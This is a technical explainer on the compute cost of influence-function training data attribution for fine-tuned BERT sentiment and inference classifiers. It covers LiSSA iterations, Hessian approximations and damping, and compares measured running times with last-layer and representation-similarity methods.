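# The computing cost of influence functions for fine-tuned BERT, and of cheaper gradient and similarity methods

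## Influence scores and what must be computed to get them

Training data attribution scores training examples by how much they affected a model's output on a particular test example. If a text classifier labels a scathing film review "positive", these scores can help find the training sentences that led to that answer, which might be a mislabelled sentence or a group that share a misleading word. An influence function is one way to compute the scores. It uses first and second derivatives of the model's error to estimate how the error on the test example would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The technique comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

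The computing time depends mostly on how much of the model the estimate covers. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reports times for a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. An influence function over the top five layers took about five minutes per test example. One over only the last linear layer took under 0.01 seconds, and comparing the model's internal vectors took under 0.0001 seconds.

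### The classifier

Google trained BERT on books and Wikipedia, largely by having it fill in masked words. A user then adapts it to a task with a much smaller set of labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. Devlin and Chang (2018) explain in *Open Sourcing BERT* that training is split this way because most task-specific datasets hold between a few thousand and a few hundred thousand labelled examples, and neural language models do better with millions.

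Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each training example, the model assigns a probability to every possible label, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability. The loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training repeatedly moves the parameters in small steps against the gradient. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes curvature, which is how each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. If p is the number of parameters included in the estimate, a gradient has p entries and the Hessian has p².

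For BERT, p can be very large. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes, and the smaller, BERT-base, has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters. Each layer represents every word or word fragment as a vector of 768 numbers, which it widens to 3,072 partway through. A layer has four matrices of 768 by 768, two of 768 by 3,072, and some small vectors, for a total of about 7.1 million parameters. The twelve layers hold 85 million, and most of the rest are in a table of vectors for a vocabulary of 30,000 word fragments.

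To classify a text, BERT processes it with a special marker in front, and the final 768-number vector at the marker's position represents the whole input. A linear layer multiplies this vector by 768 weights for each label, or 1,536 weights for two labels. This layer is the only new part of the model, but standard fine-tuning updates all the other parameters too.

### The tasks

SST-2 is the two-label version of the sentiment dataset that Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. It consists of sentences from film reviews, which human annotators marked for sentiment. Papers use the name for training sets of different sizes. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used 6,920 training and 1,821 test examples, while the version on which Devlin and colleagues tested BERT has about 67,000 training examples, so two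 papers' figures for the computation needed on SST-2 may not be comparable.

MNLI is a dataset for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). Williams, Nangia and Bowman (*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, 2017) gave crowdworkers a premise and asked for three hypotheses: one that must be true if the premise is (entailment), one that must be false (contradiction), and one that fits neither description (neutral). For example, "I am a lacto-vegetarian" paired with a sentence about liking cheese too much to give up dairy is neutral. The training set has 392,702 pairs, but influence studies on BERT have typically used a random 10,000 because the full set would require too much computation.

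HANS is a test set for models trained on MNLI. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that such models take a shortcut and answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the words of the premise. The shortcut usually works in MNLI's training data, where they counted 2,158 pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. To test for it, they generated 30,000 pairs from templates. The shortcut, or a narrower form of it, gives the wrong answer on half of these pairs. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT got 39% right on one type of pair that breaks the word-overlap shortcut and 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object.

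HANS is useful for attribution because researchers know in advance which training examples to suspect, namely pairs with high word overlap and an "entailment" label. In an example from *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020), a BERT classifier correctly judged that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". The training pairs with the most supportive scores included one with two identical sentences and one that matched "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". Neither pair involves the passive voice, but both are what one would expect if the classifier relied on word overlap.

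### Leave-one-out retraining

The direct way to measure the effect of a training example is to delete it, fine-tune the model again, and see how much the loss on the test example changes. This is called leave-one-out retraining. Scoring a training set of n examples this way takes n retrainings.

Timings in the documentation of Hugging Face, a company that distributes code for BERT, give a rough estimate of the total computing time. Fine-tuning BERT-base for three passes over a paraphrase dataset of about 3,600 examples took 27 seconds on a V100 graphics processor and just under ten minutes on an older K-80. At the V100's speed, one run over the 6,920 examples of SST-2 would take about 52 seconds, and 6,920 such runs would take about four days. Both the number of runs and the length of each run grow with n, so the total time grows with the square of n. For the full MNLI training set, the total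 would be about 37 years.

The four days of retraining are needed only once, since the same retrained models serve for every test example, but the results are noisy. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes classical attribution as treating training as deterministic, so that the same data always produce the same model. Fine-tuning BERT, however, involves a random order of examples, random starting weights for the classifier, and dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the internal values at each step. Two runs on identical data therefore give different models, and that difference can easily outweigh the effect of removing one sentence among thousands. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, list this sensitivity among the reasons for doubting leave-one-out scores even as an ideal. Averaging out the noise takes repeated runs for every deletion,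 and ten repeats would turn the four days into about six weeks.

### The influence formula

Koh and Liang avoid retraining by asking about a very small change. Write L(z) for the loss on a training example z, and R for the average loss over all n training examples. They start from parameters θ that minimise R, then give z a little extra weight ε, so that the quantity to minimise becomes R + εL(z). At the new minimum the gradient of this sum is zero. They expand that condition around the old parameters, where the gradient of R is already zero, and drop every term smaller than ε. What is left relates the shift in the parameters, Δθ, to the Hessian H of the training loss:

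H Δθ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, and so Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. The shift changes the loss on a test example t by the dot product of Δθ with the test gradient. Per unit of added weight, the influence of z on t is

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Deleting z means setting ε to −1/n, so the formula predicts that deletion changes the test loss by −I(z, t)/n. If I is negative, the example is helpful, because giving it more weight lowers the test loss. Many later papers reverse the sign, including Han and colleagues, who use a positive score to mean that a training example supports the prediction. They also compute the test loss with the label the model predicted instead of the correct one. This suits someone who wants to know why the model made that prediction, and it doesn't require a labeled test example.

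The inverse Hessian is the factor that takes the most computation. To see its effect, suppose a model has two parameters, the training loss has curvature 4 along the first and 0.1 along the second, and the test and training gradients are both (1, 1). The plain dot product of the gradients is 2, with each parameter contributing 1. The inverse Hessian divides each contribution by the curvature, giving 0.25 + 10, so nearly all of the total comes from the second parameter. Moving along a flat direction hardly changes the fit to the other training examples, so a single example can move the model far in that direction. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points.

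### The assumptions, and how BERT breaks them

The derivation requires a training loss that is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction and has a single lowest point. It also requires that training has reached that point. BERT's loss is twice differentiable because its activation function, GELU, is smooth, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that BERT does not meet the other two conditions. Devlin and colleagues recommend two to four passes over the data, and practitioners often stop early to avoid overfitting, so training can end before the loss reaches its minimum. With 110 million parameters and a few thousand examples, many parameter settings fit the data about equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions and may curve downward in others.

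In the two-parameter example, a curvature of zero would mean dividing by zero. A curvature of −0.1 would turn the contribution of +10 into −10 and so reverse the conclusion about the training example. The usual remedy, which Koh and Liang adopted, is damping, which means adding a small positive number to every entry on the Hessian's diagonal. Damping of 0.2 would raise −0.1 to 0.1, restoring the sign, and would raise the other curvature only from 4 to 4.2. Koh and Liang make a separate argument for models whose training stopped before reaching a minimum. If the parameters are close to a minimum, a single Newton step (a jump to the lowest point of a quadratic approximation to the loss) splits into a part that the influence formula captures and a part that is the same for every training example and so does not affect the ranking.

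These repairs change what the score means. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, point out that damping is equivalent to a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters. The damped estimate therefore approximates a model that continues training from its existing weights and stays near them, whereas leave-one-out retraining starts afresh. They split the mismatch between the two into five parts and measured each on several kinds of network. The different starting point, the penalty and the unfinished training accounted for most of the mismatch. The errors from linearising and from approximating the inverse Hessian were at least ten times smaller for most networks. If this also holds for fine-tuned BERT, computing a more exact inverse would do little to bring the scores closer to leave-one-out retraining.

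### What has to be computed

For one test example, the formula requires a test gradient, an inverse-Hessian-vector product (the inverse Hessian multiplied by a single gradient), and the gradients of all n training examples. The test gradient takes only one forward and one backward pass through the model. Koh and Liang multiply the inverse Hessian by the test gradient first and keep the resulting vector of p numbers. Each training example then requires only its own gradient and a dot product with that vector. Multiplying the inverse Hessian by the training gradients first would take n inverse-Hessian-vector products instead of one.

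Computing even one such product directly is infeasible. Forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, and for all of BERT-base the matrix would have about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ entries, which would fill 48 petabytes at four bytes each. (Pezeshkpour and colleagues estimate about 12 petabytes, which allows roughly one byte per entry.) Practical methods never build the matrix. The BERT studies use LiSSA, an iterative algorithm that approximates the product from many small random batches of training data.

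The training gradients do not depend on the test example, so in principle they can be computed once and reused, but storing them takes n × p numbers. The sizes below are based on BERT-base's dimensions and the 6,920 training examples of SST-2, at four bytes per number.

| Parameters included | p | Entries in the Hessian | Storage for all training gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of BERT-base | 110 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3 terabytes |
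| Top five layers and classifier | 35 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1 terabyte |
| Classifier only | 1,536 | 2.4 million | 43 megabytes |

If there isn't a terabyte available to store the training gradients, they must all be recomputed for each new test example. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) names this recomputation and the Hessian as main obstacles to using influence functions. Scoring m test examples this way takes m test gradients, m inverse-Hessian-vector products and m × n training gradients. If only the classifier's parameters are used, the training gradients can be computed in one pass over the data and kept in memory, and the full Hessian takes up less than ten megabytes.

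## Computing influence over BERT's top layers, step by step

Computing influence over only the top layers leaves out more than half of BERT, but the Hessian is still far too large to store. For the top five layers and a two-label classifier, the number of parameters p is about 35.4 million, and the Hessian would fill 5 petabytes in 32-bit numbers. A graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold about 1/60,000 of it. Inverting it would take on the order of p³ = 4.4 × 10²² operations, or about 140 years at ten trillion operations per second. Only the final linear layer has a Hessian small enough to store and invert directly.

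The inverse-Hessian-vector product is much smaller than the Hessian. For the top five layers, it has 35.4 million entries and takes up 142 megabytes. Practical methods compute it using only products of the Hessian with other vectors.

### Hessian-vector products

The product of the Hessian with a vector v is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. Two gradients are enough to approximate it, with δ a small number:

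Hv ≈ [∇R(θ + δv) − ∇R(θ)] / δ

In the earlier example with curvatures of 4 and 0.1, moving along (1, 1) changes the gradient at a rate of 4 in its first entry and 0.1 in its second, so Hv is (4, 0.1). Software can also compute the product exactly by taking the dot product of the gradient with v and differentiating the resulting number. Koh and Liang use this technique, which Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994, and say that for one training example it takes as long as computing one gradient. In practice it takes a small multiple of that time. It also takes more memory, because the software must keep the intermediate values of the first backward pass to differentiate through them.

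R is an average over n training examples, so multiplying a vector by its full Hessian takes n single-example products, or one pass over the training data. Estimating this product from a random batch of B examples takes only B single-example products, and the estimate equals the full product on average.

### Conjugate gradient

Write g for the test gradient. The vector u = H⁻¹g is the solution of Hu = g. If every curvature is positive, it is also the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function:

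Q(u) = ½ uᵀHu − gᵀu

Conjugate gradient is the classical way to find that point. It moves downhill on Q in steps, choosing each direction so that it does not undo earlier progress. Each step requires one product with the full Hessian. An exact solution can take p steps, but a good approximation usually takes far fewer. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (Fisher, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of steps as proportional to √κ times a logarithm that depends on the desired accuracy, where κ is roughly the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. If the curvatures range from 0.01 to 100, κ is 10,000 and √κ is 100. For each test example, a hundred steps on the 6,920 training examples of SST-2 require 692,000 single-example products.

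In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024), conjugate gradient worked on small networks for tabular data but took too long to run on a BERT classifier for SST-2. Each conjugate gradient step required a pass over about 67,000 sentences, because the experiment used the larger version of SST-2.

Fisher and colleagues bound the number of products that stochastic gradient descent needs when it uses one random training example per step. The bound grows with κ and with the noise from sampling, but it does not depend on n. In Koh and Liang's experiments, LiSSA, which also uses sampling, was much faster than conjugate gradient.

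### The LiSSA recursion

Naman Agarwal, Brian Bullins and Elad Hazan developed LiSSA, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm. It extends a school formula to matrices. For a number h between 0 and 2,

1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³ + …

so repeated multiplication and addition can replace division. With the Hessian in place of h, and the whole series multiplied by g, each further term takes one more Hessian-vector product. The full procedure has five settings: the number of steps J, the number of repeats T, the batch size B, the damping λ and a scale c.

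1. Compute the test gradient g and set u₀ = g.
2. At each step j from 1 to J, draw B random training examples and compute the product of their average Hessian, Hⱼ, with the current vector. Then set uⱼ = g + uⱼ₋₁ − (Hⱼuⱼ₋₁ + λuⱼ₋₁)/c.
3. Divide the final vector u_J by c.
4. Run steps 1 to 3 T times with fresh random batches, and average the results.
5. For each training example, compute the gradient, take its dot product with the averaged vector, and reverse the sign.

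If the recursion settles, uⱼ equals uⱼ₋₁ and the two cancel, leaving (H + λI)u = cg, where I is the identity matrix. Dividing u by c then gives the damped inverse-Hessian-vector product. λ is inside the brackets so that λu is also divided by c. If a program subtracts λu without dividing it by c, the recursion settles on an answer with damping of cλ, so a nominal damping of 0.01 with a scale of 100 becomes a damping of 1.

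Fisher and colleagues show that LiSSA is the same algorithm as stochastic gradient descent on Q. The scale c is the inverse of the learning rate, so a large c means small, safe steps. Like gradient descent, LiSSA therefore diverges if the steps are too large and stops before converging if there are too few of them.

### A worked example

A Hessian has p perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions along which multiplying by the Hessian only stretches or shrinks a vector. The stretching factor, called the eigenvalue, equals the curvature in that direction. If the batches are large enough for Hⱼ to be close to H, LiSSA acts on each direction separately, so we can follow it one component at a time. If g has a component of 1 along some direction, the exact answer along that direction is 1 / (curvature + damping).

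| Curvature | Damping λ | Scale c | Exact answer | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 64 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 50 | 43.5 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 9.6 | 63 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | overflow |
| 2.5 | 0 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −0.005 | 0 | 1 | −200 | 131 | 29,000 |
| −0.005 | 0.01 | 1 | 200 | 79 | 199 |

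With a curvature of 0.5, each step halves the remaining error, and ten steps give 1.999, close to the exact answer of 2. With a curvature of 0.01, each step removes only 1% of the remaining error. Low-curvature directions therefore converge slowly, and they can dominate the influence score because their answers are the largest.

In a direction with a curvature of 2.5, each step multiplies the error by −1.5, so the estimate swings between ever larger positive and negative values. The original proof of convergence, as *HyperINF* (2024) restates it, covers curvatures up to 1. Between 1 and 2, the error changes sign at every step but still shrinks. The same scale divides the curvature in every direction, so it has to be large enough for the direction with the highest curvature. A scale of 10 reduces 2.5 to 0.25 and stops the divergence, but it also reduces 0.01 to 0.001, so a direction with that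 curvature takes ten times as many steps.

Damping does little for steep directions, since the iteration still diverges after adding 0.01 to a curvature of 2.5. It helps with flat and negative ones. Damping of 0.01 raises a curvature of 0.01 to 0.02, which halves both the exact answer and the number of steps needed. It also raises a curvature of −0.005 to 0.005, which makes the iteration converge, and no choice of scale can do that. With c = 10 and no damping, a curvature of −0.005 gives 130 after 1,000 steps, which looks reasonable but will keep growing without limit.

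Stopping early acts much like damping. In a perfectly flat direction without damping, the exact answer is infinite, but J steps at scale c give (J + 1)/c. This limits the answer about as much as damping of c/J would. With 5,000 steps and a scale of 100, the equivalent damping is 0.02, more than the 0.01 that many studies set deliberately.

### Noise from small batches

With real batches, the curvature in each direction varies from step to step, and this variation alone can make LiSSA diverge. Suppose one training example in ten has a curvature of 10 in some direction and the rest have 0, so the average is 1. With the full Hessian, LiSSA would reach the answer in that direction in one step. With single-example batches and no scaling, about nine steps in ten leave the error unchanged and one multiplies it by −9, so the average squared error grows about ninefold per step. A batch of 100 cuts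 the variance of the curvature from 9 to 0.09, and the average squared error then shrinks by about 91% per step until it nears a floor set by sampling noise.

Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, turn this into rules for choosing the settings. The scale should equal the largest curvature plus the damping. The batch size should be at least about twice the ratio of the sum of the curvatures to the largest one. The number of steps should be a small multiple of the scale divided by the damping. Hessian-vector products with random vectors can provide estimates of both the sum and the largest curvature, and these need to be computed only once per model.

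They measured a largest curvature of about 270 for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, and about 780 for a language model with 1.3 billion. Both are far above 2. They recommend only 150 and 500 steps for these models, but with damping of 5. With damping of 0.01, ResNet-18 would need about 54,000 steps under the same rule. They did not measure a BERT classifier, so anyone who does not estimate its largest curvature has to guess it.

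The evidence about batch size is conflicting. When Klochkov and Liu ran LiSSA on ResNet-18, the average of ten runs with batches of 10 converged more slowly than one run with batches of 100, although both processed the same amount of data. Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) write in *FASTIF* that the usual practice for language models is a single run with the largest batch that fits in memory. However, they found that averaging a few runs with one example per batch was enough for BERT on MNLI. They measured error as the distance from the result of their setting that used the most computation, so they would have missed any error common to all the settings. The two results may also differ because the models do, since the batch size needed depends on how the curvature is spread over directions.

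### The true Hessian or the Gauss-Newton approximation

Damping can make up for negative curvature only if it exceeds the most negative eigenvalue in size. The Gauss-Newton approximation removes negative curvature altogether. A classifier first computes a raw score for each label and then turns the scores into probabilities. The Hessian of the loss on one example accordingly splits into two parts:

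H = DᵀSD + Σₖ (qₖ − yₖ)∇²fₖ

Here fₖ is the raw score for label k, qₖ is its probability, and yₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. D holds the derivatives of the scores with respect to the parameters, and S is the matrix diag(q) − qqᵀ. The term with S comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the scores and cannot be negative. Gauss-Newton drops the sum, which comes from the curvature of the network and can have either sign. The sum is small anyway on training examples that the model fits well, because qₖ is close to yₖ.

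A good fit also shrinks the remaining part of the curvature. With two labels, every entry of S has size q₁q₂, which is 0.25 for an undecided model, 0.09 at 90% confidence and about 0.01 at 99%. A fine-tuned classifier that is confident about nearly all its training sentences may therefore have little curvature in most directions. If so, the choice of damping matters a great deal.

The Gauss-Newton product can be computed without differentiating twice. In Klochkov and Liu's version, the program shifts the parameters slightly along u and then against it, runs the model each time, and uses the difference in scores to get Du. It then runs a third forward pass at the original parameters, multiplies Du by S, and sends the result back through the network in an ordinary backward pass. By the usual rule of thumb that a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, the product takes as long as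 five forward passes, and a gradient takes as long as three.

Wei and colleagues ran LiSSA with both the true Hessian and the Gauss-Newton approximation. On SST-2, the true-Hessian version ran out of graphics memory on a cluster where most processors had 32 gigabytes, while the Gauss-Newton version finished. The intermediate values for double differentiation probably used up the memory, since LiSSA has to keep only about three vectors, each taking up 440 megabytes even for all 110 million parameters. If so, smaller batches or shorter inputs would help. Wei and colleagues also compared each method's scores with the effect of training the finished model a little further with and without a given example. Where the true-Hessian version did run, its scores were consistently further from that effect than the Gauss-Newton scores.

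### Operations per test example

With LiSSA, the inverse-Hessian-vector product for one test example takes J × T × B single-example Hessian-vector products. Computing influence also requires the test gradient and the n training gradients. Like Koh and Liang, the table counts a Hessian-vector product as one gradient, which somewhat understates LiSSA's computation. The batch size of 16 is only an example.

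| Training set | J, T, B | Hessian-vector products | Training gradients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (6,920) | 5,000, 1, 1 | 5,000 | 6,920 | 11,921 |
| SST-2 (6,920) | 5,000, 10, 1 | 50,000 | 6,920 | 56,921 |
| SST-2 (6,920) | 5,000, 1, 16 | 80,000 | 6,920 | 86,921 |
| Full MNLI (392,702) | 5,000, 1, 16 | 80,000 | 392,702 | 472,703 |

For comparison, fine-tuning on SST-2 for three passes takes 20,760 gradients. With batches of 16, explaining a single prediction takes about four times as much computation as fine-tuning the model. LiSSA takes most of the computation on SST-2, but the training gradients take most of it on the full MNLI training set, so a faster solver alone would save little there.

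Koh and Liang used the second row's settings on a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters. With 50,000 random draws, fewer than the number of training images, the scores closely matched leave-one-out retraining. A single repeat gave noisier scores but still identified the most influential images. That model was convex and about 4,500 times smaller than BERT's top five layers, so its settings are only a starting point for BERT.

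The number of operations only roughly predicts running time. The J steps must run in sequence, because each starts from the previous vector. But a processor can handle the B examples in a batch together, and separate processors can run the T repeats or divide up the training gradients. Ten repeats on ten processors therefore take little longer than one repeat, while doubling J doubles the solver's running time.

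Leaving out the lower layers reduces computing time by less than it reduces the parameter count. The top five layers have about a third of BERT's parameters, but every example must still pass forward through all twelve layers, and only the backward pass stops early. If a backward pass through a layer takes as much work as two forward passes, a gradient takes 12 + 10 = 22 units of work instead of 36, a saving of about 40%. Storing the seventh layer's output for every training example would reduce this to 15 units. For SST-2, the stored outputs take up less than 3 gigabytes, even at 128 word fragments per sentence.

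### Choosing the settings and recognising failure

Studies differ in how many layers they include. Han and colleagues froze the first eight layers during fine-tuning and computed influence over the last four and the classifier, about 28.4 million parameters. Guo and colleagues describe freezing the lower nine layers and report 14.7 million trainable parameters. The three remaining layers would have 21.3 million, however, and the reported count fits two layers plus the small pooling layer that BERT applies to the marker's vector. In both studies, the estimate covers every parameter that fine-tuning could change. Computing influence over only the top layers of a model whose lower layers were also fine-tuned is a further approximation, because the formula then assumes that giving a training example more weight would not have changed the lower layers.

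Pezeshkpour and colleagues report that LiSSA became increasingly unstable as they added layers and was sensitive to the norm (length) of the estimated vector. They used a large scale to help it converge. The instability arises at least partly from how the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix change as it grows. When the Hessian gains rows and columns for new parameters, its largest eigenvalue can only rise or stay the same, and its smallest can only fall or stay the same. Each added layer can therefore raise the largest eigenvalue above the limit set by the scale, or make the smallest too negative for the damping to offset, so settings that work for two layers may fail for five.

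Wei and colleagues ran 5,000 steps with one repeat and damping of 0.01. They tried scales of 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500, and kept the smallest one that did not diverge. This procedure avoids divergence but doesn't guarantee that the estimate has converged. Under the recursion above, the exact answer for a perfectly flat direction with damping of 0.01 is 100. After 5,000 steps, the estimate is 99 at a scale of 10, 39 at a scale of 100 and about 10 at a scale of 500. *HyperINF* says it is common to assume that LiSSA has converged after a reasonable number of steps, and cites work that questions this assumption.

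Damping is harder to choose, because it changes both LiSSA's speed and the quantity it estimates. Wei and colleagues found that a damping of 0.01 matched further training better than 0.001 did, and that the match kept improving as they raised the damping. As the damping λ grows, (H + λI)⁻¹g approaches g/λ, so the influence score approaches a rescaled dot product of two gradients. If heavier damping always improves the match, the Hessian may not be adding much to the score's accuracy.

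Fisher and colleagues instead looked for the least damping that works. They found that the Hessians of two fine-tuned language models, BART-base and DistilGPT-2, had negative eigenvalues, so Q has no lowest point. They raised λ until Q, with the damping included, stopped falling without limit during the run. Someone using LiSSA can track Q with almost no extra computation, since each step already computes the product of the batch Hessian with u.

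The simplest check for problems is the norm of u. If it grows by a constant factor per step, then a curvature exceeds twice the scale, the batches are too small, or some curvature is negative even after damping. Raising the scale fixes the first two problems but only slows the third. A slowly rising norm usually means too few steps. A norm that has levelled off is only weak evidence of convergence, because directions that converge slowly may contribute little to the norm and still affect the ranking of training examples. A more direct test is to multiply the final vector by the damped Hessian, averaged over a large sample of training examples, and compare the result with g. If the estimate has converged, the two should nearly match. On SST-2 the test takes at most 6,920 more Hessian-vector products, and it is needed for only a few test examples before the same settings are used for the rest.

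## Measured running times, and the cost of a whole test set

Operation counts don't show how fast a processor performs the operations, so planning a compute budget also requires measured running times. Few papers report any for BERT classifiers.

| Study | Parameters in the estimate | Training set | Processor | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Top four layers and classifier | 10,000 examples | One RTX 2080 Ti | About 10 minutes per test example |
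| Pezeshkpour and colleagues | Top five layers | SST-2 (6,920) | Maxwell Titan from 2015 | About 5 minutes per test example |
| Pezeshkpour and colleagues | Last linear layer | SST-2 (6,920) | Same | Under 0.01 seconds per test example |
| Pezeshkpour and colleagues | None (representation similarity) | SST-2 (6,920) | Same | Under 0.0001 seconds per test example |
| Wei and colleagues | All of BERT-base | SST-2 (about 67,000) | Mostly V100s | About 500 hours in total, including an image classifier |

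The ten-minute estimate is longer than the five-minute one even though it covers fewer layers and ran on a card released three years later that does about twice as many operations per second. The larger training set explains some of the extra time. The rest probably comes from LiSSA's settings, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues report only that they used a large scale. Guo and colleagues started from a much slower baseline of about two hours per test example on MNLI.

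### What the ten minutes cover

Han and colleagues published their program as *Influence function analysis*, along with the settings for the paper's experiments. For each test example, the program does the following:

1. It runs the model to find the predicted label and computes the test gradient for that label.
2. It runs LiSSA once, with 2,500 steps and batches of 8. This takes 20,000 single-example Hessian-vector products, or two passes over the training set.
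3. It goes through the 10,000 training examples one at a time, computes each gradient, and takes its dot product with LiSSA's result.
4. It saves the 10,000 scores.

Fine-tuning, loading the model and splitting the training texts into word fragments all happen before this loop. The loop computes about 30,000 gradients or Hessian-vector products, averaging 20 milliseconds each. Fine-tuning the classifier took three passes over the same 10,000 examples, which also required 30,000 gradients. Explaining one prediction therefore takes at least as much computation as fine-tuning the model.

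Some of this work is avoidable. The program pads every text to 128 word fragments, although most film-review sentences are much shorter. It processes the training gradients one at a time, which leaves most of a modern graphics processor idle. It also recomputes the same 10,000 training gradients for every test example. The program leaves dropout on, which makes these gradients noisy, but it resets the random seed before each test example, so the noise is the same each time.

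Recomputing the training gradients for each of the 50 SST-2 predictions that Han and colleagues explained takes 500,000 gradient computations, when 10,000 would be enough. Storing the gradients would take 1.1 terabytes, but the program could avoid this by running LiSSA for all 50 test examples first and keeping the 50 resulting vectors, which take up 5.7 gigabytes. It could then go through the training set once, computing each gradient's dot product with all 50 vectors before discarding the gradient. LiSSA would still have to run 50 times.

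The ten minutes also depend on very heavy damping. The settings give a damping of 0.003 and a scale of 10,000, but *Influence function analysis* subtracts the damping term without dividing it by the scale, so the effective damping is 0.003 × 10,000 = 30. A direction with a curvature of 1 then gets a weight of 1/31 and a completely flat direction gets 1/30, so the Hessian makes almost no difference to the score except in the steepest directions.

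This heavy damping is also why 2,500 steps are enough. In a flat direction, each step removes 0.3% of the remaining error, so about 0.05% of the initial error is left at the end. With an effective damping of 0.003 and the same scale, reaching that accuracy would take about 25 million steps, or 10,000 times as many. A smaller scale would reduce that number, if LiSSA still converged. The ten-minute figure applies to an estimate close to a plain dot product of gradients.

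### Multiplying by the number of test examples

If each test example takes the same time and the method shares no work between examples, the total time is the time per example multiplied by m, the number of test examples. In the table below, 1,821 is the size of the SST-2 test set, and 9,815 is the size of the MNLI development set on which Han and colleagues measured their classifier's accuracy.

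| Method and time per test example | m = 1 | m = 100 | m = 1,821 | m = 9,815 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top four layers, 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 17 hours | 12.6 days | 68 days |
| Top five layers, 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 8.3 hours | 6.3 days | 34 days |
| Last linear layer, at most 0.01 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 18 seconds | 98 seconds |
| Representation similarity, at most 0.0001 seconds | 0.0001 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 1 second |

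By these figures, top-layer influence takes at least 30,000 times as long as last-layer influence and at least 3 million times as long as representation similarity. These ratios are minimums because the times for the two faster methods are upper limits.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues estimated that computing top-layer influence for the full SST-2 test set would take "about 6 days", by extrapolating from the time for one test example. They used top-layer influence only to compare its rankings with those of other methods, on 100 test and 500 training examples from each dataset. At five minutes each, 100 test examples take a little over eight hours. Their other experiments used last-layer influence.

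Extrapolating in m is reasonable because LiSSA runs the same number of steps for every test example. But Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not say whether the five minutes cover all 6,920 training examples or only the 500 in their comparison. If they cover only 500, computing the other 6,420 gradients would add about two minutes per test example at the average speed of Han and colleagues' program, bringing the total to nearly nine days.

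Running times like these help explain why the published experiments are small. Han and colleagues explained 50 SST-2 and 30 HANS predictions, which takes about 13 hours at ten minutes each. They also recomputed the scores after removing a word from the test input, repeating this for three different words per example, which adds 240 runs, or another 40 hours. They say they chose a smaller BERT model because of the computing time.

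### What the short times leave out

The running times for last-layer influence and representation similarity cover much less of the work than the five-minute figure. Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not list what they timed, but the graphics card's speed rules out some possibilities.

Running a sentence of 25 word fragments through BERT's twelve layers takes about 4 billion operations. The 2015 Titan can do at most about 7 trillion operations per second, so this takes at least 0.0006 seconds, six times the upper limit reported for representation similarity. The reported time therefore cannot include running the model on the test sentence or the training set. It is consistent with comparing one stored vector with 6,920 others, since the Titan can read those 21 megabytes of vectors from its memory in about 0.00006 seconds.

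The 0.01 seconds for last-layer influence is enough time to run the model on the test sentence, but not on the 6,920 training sentences, which would take at least 4 seconds. It is also too short for a LiSSA run of 5,000 steps, because each step would have to finish in two millionths of a second, and a graphics processor takes longer than that just to start an operation. The figure presumably covers a multiplication by an inverse Hessian that the program had already computed. Leaving out the inversion hardly matters, because inverting a Hessian for 1,536 parameters takes about as many operations as running BERT on one sentence.

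Running the model on the training set is the main one-off computation in both methods. The Hugging Face timings in the first section give a rough estimate. If a forward pass takes a third as long as a full gradient, the 6,920 sentences take about 6 seconds on a V100 and about two minutes on a K-80. The Titan's speed is between the two, and closer to the K-80's.

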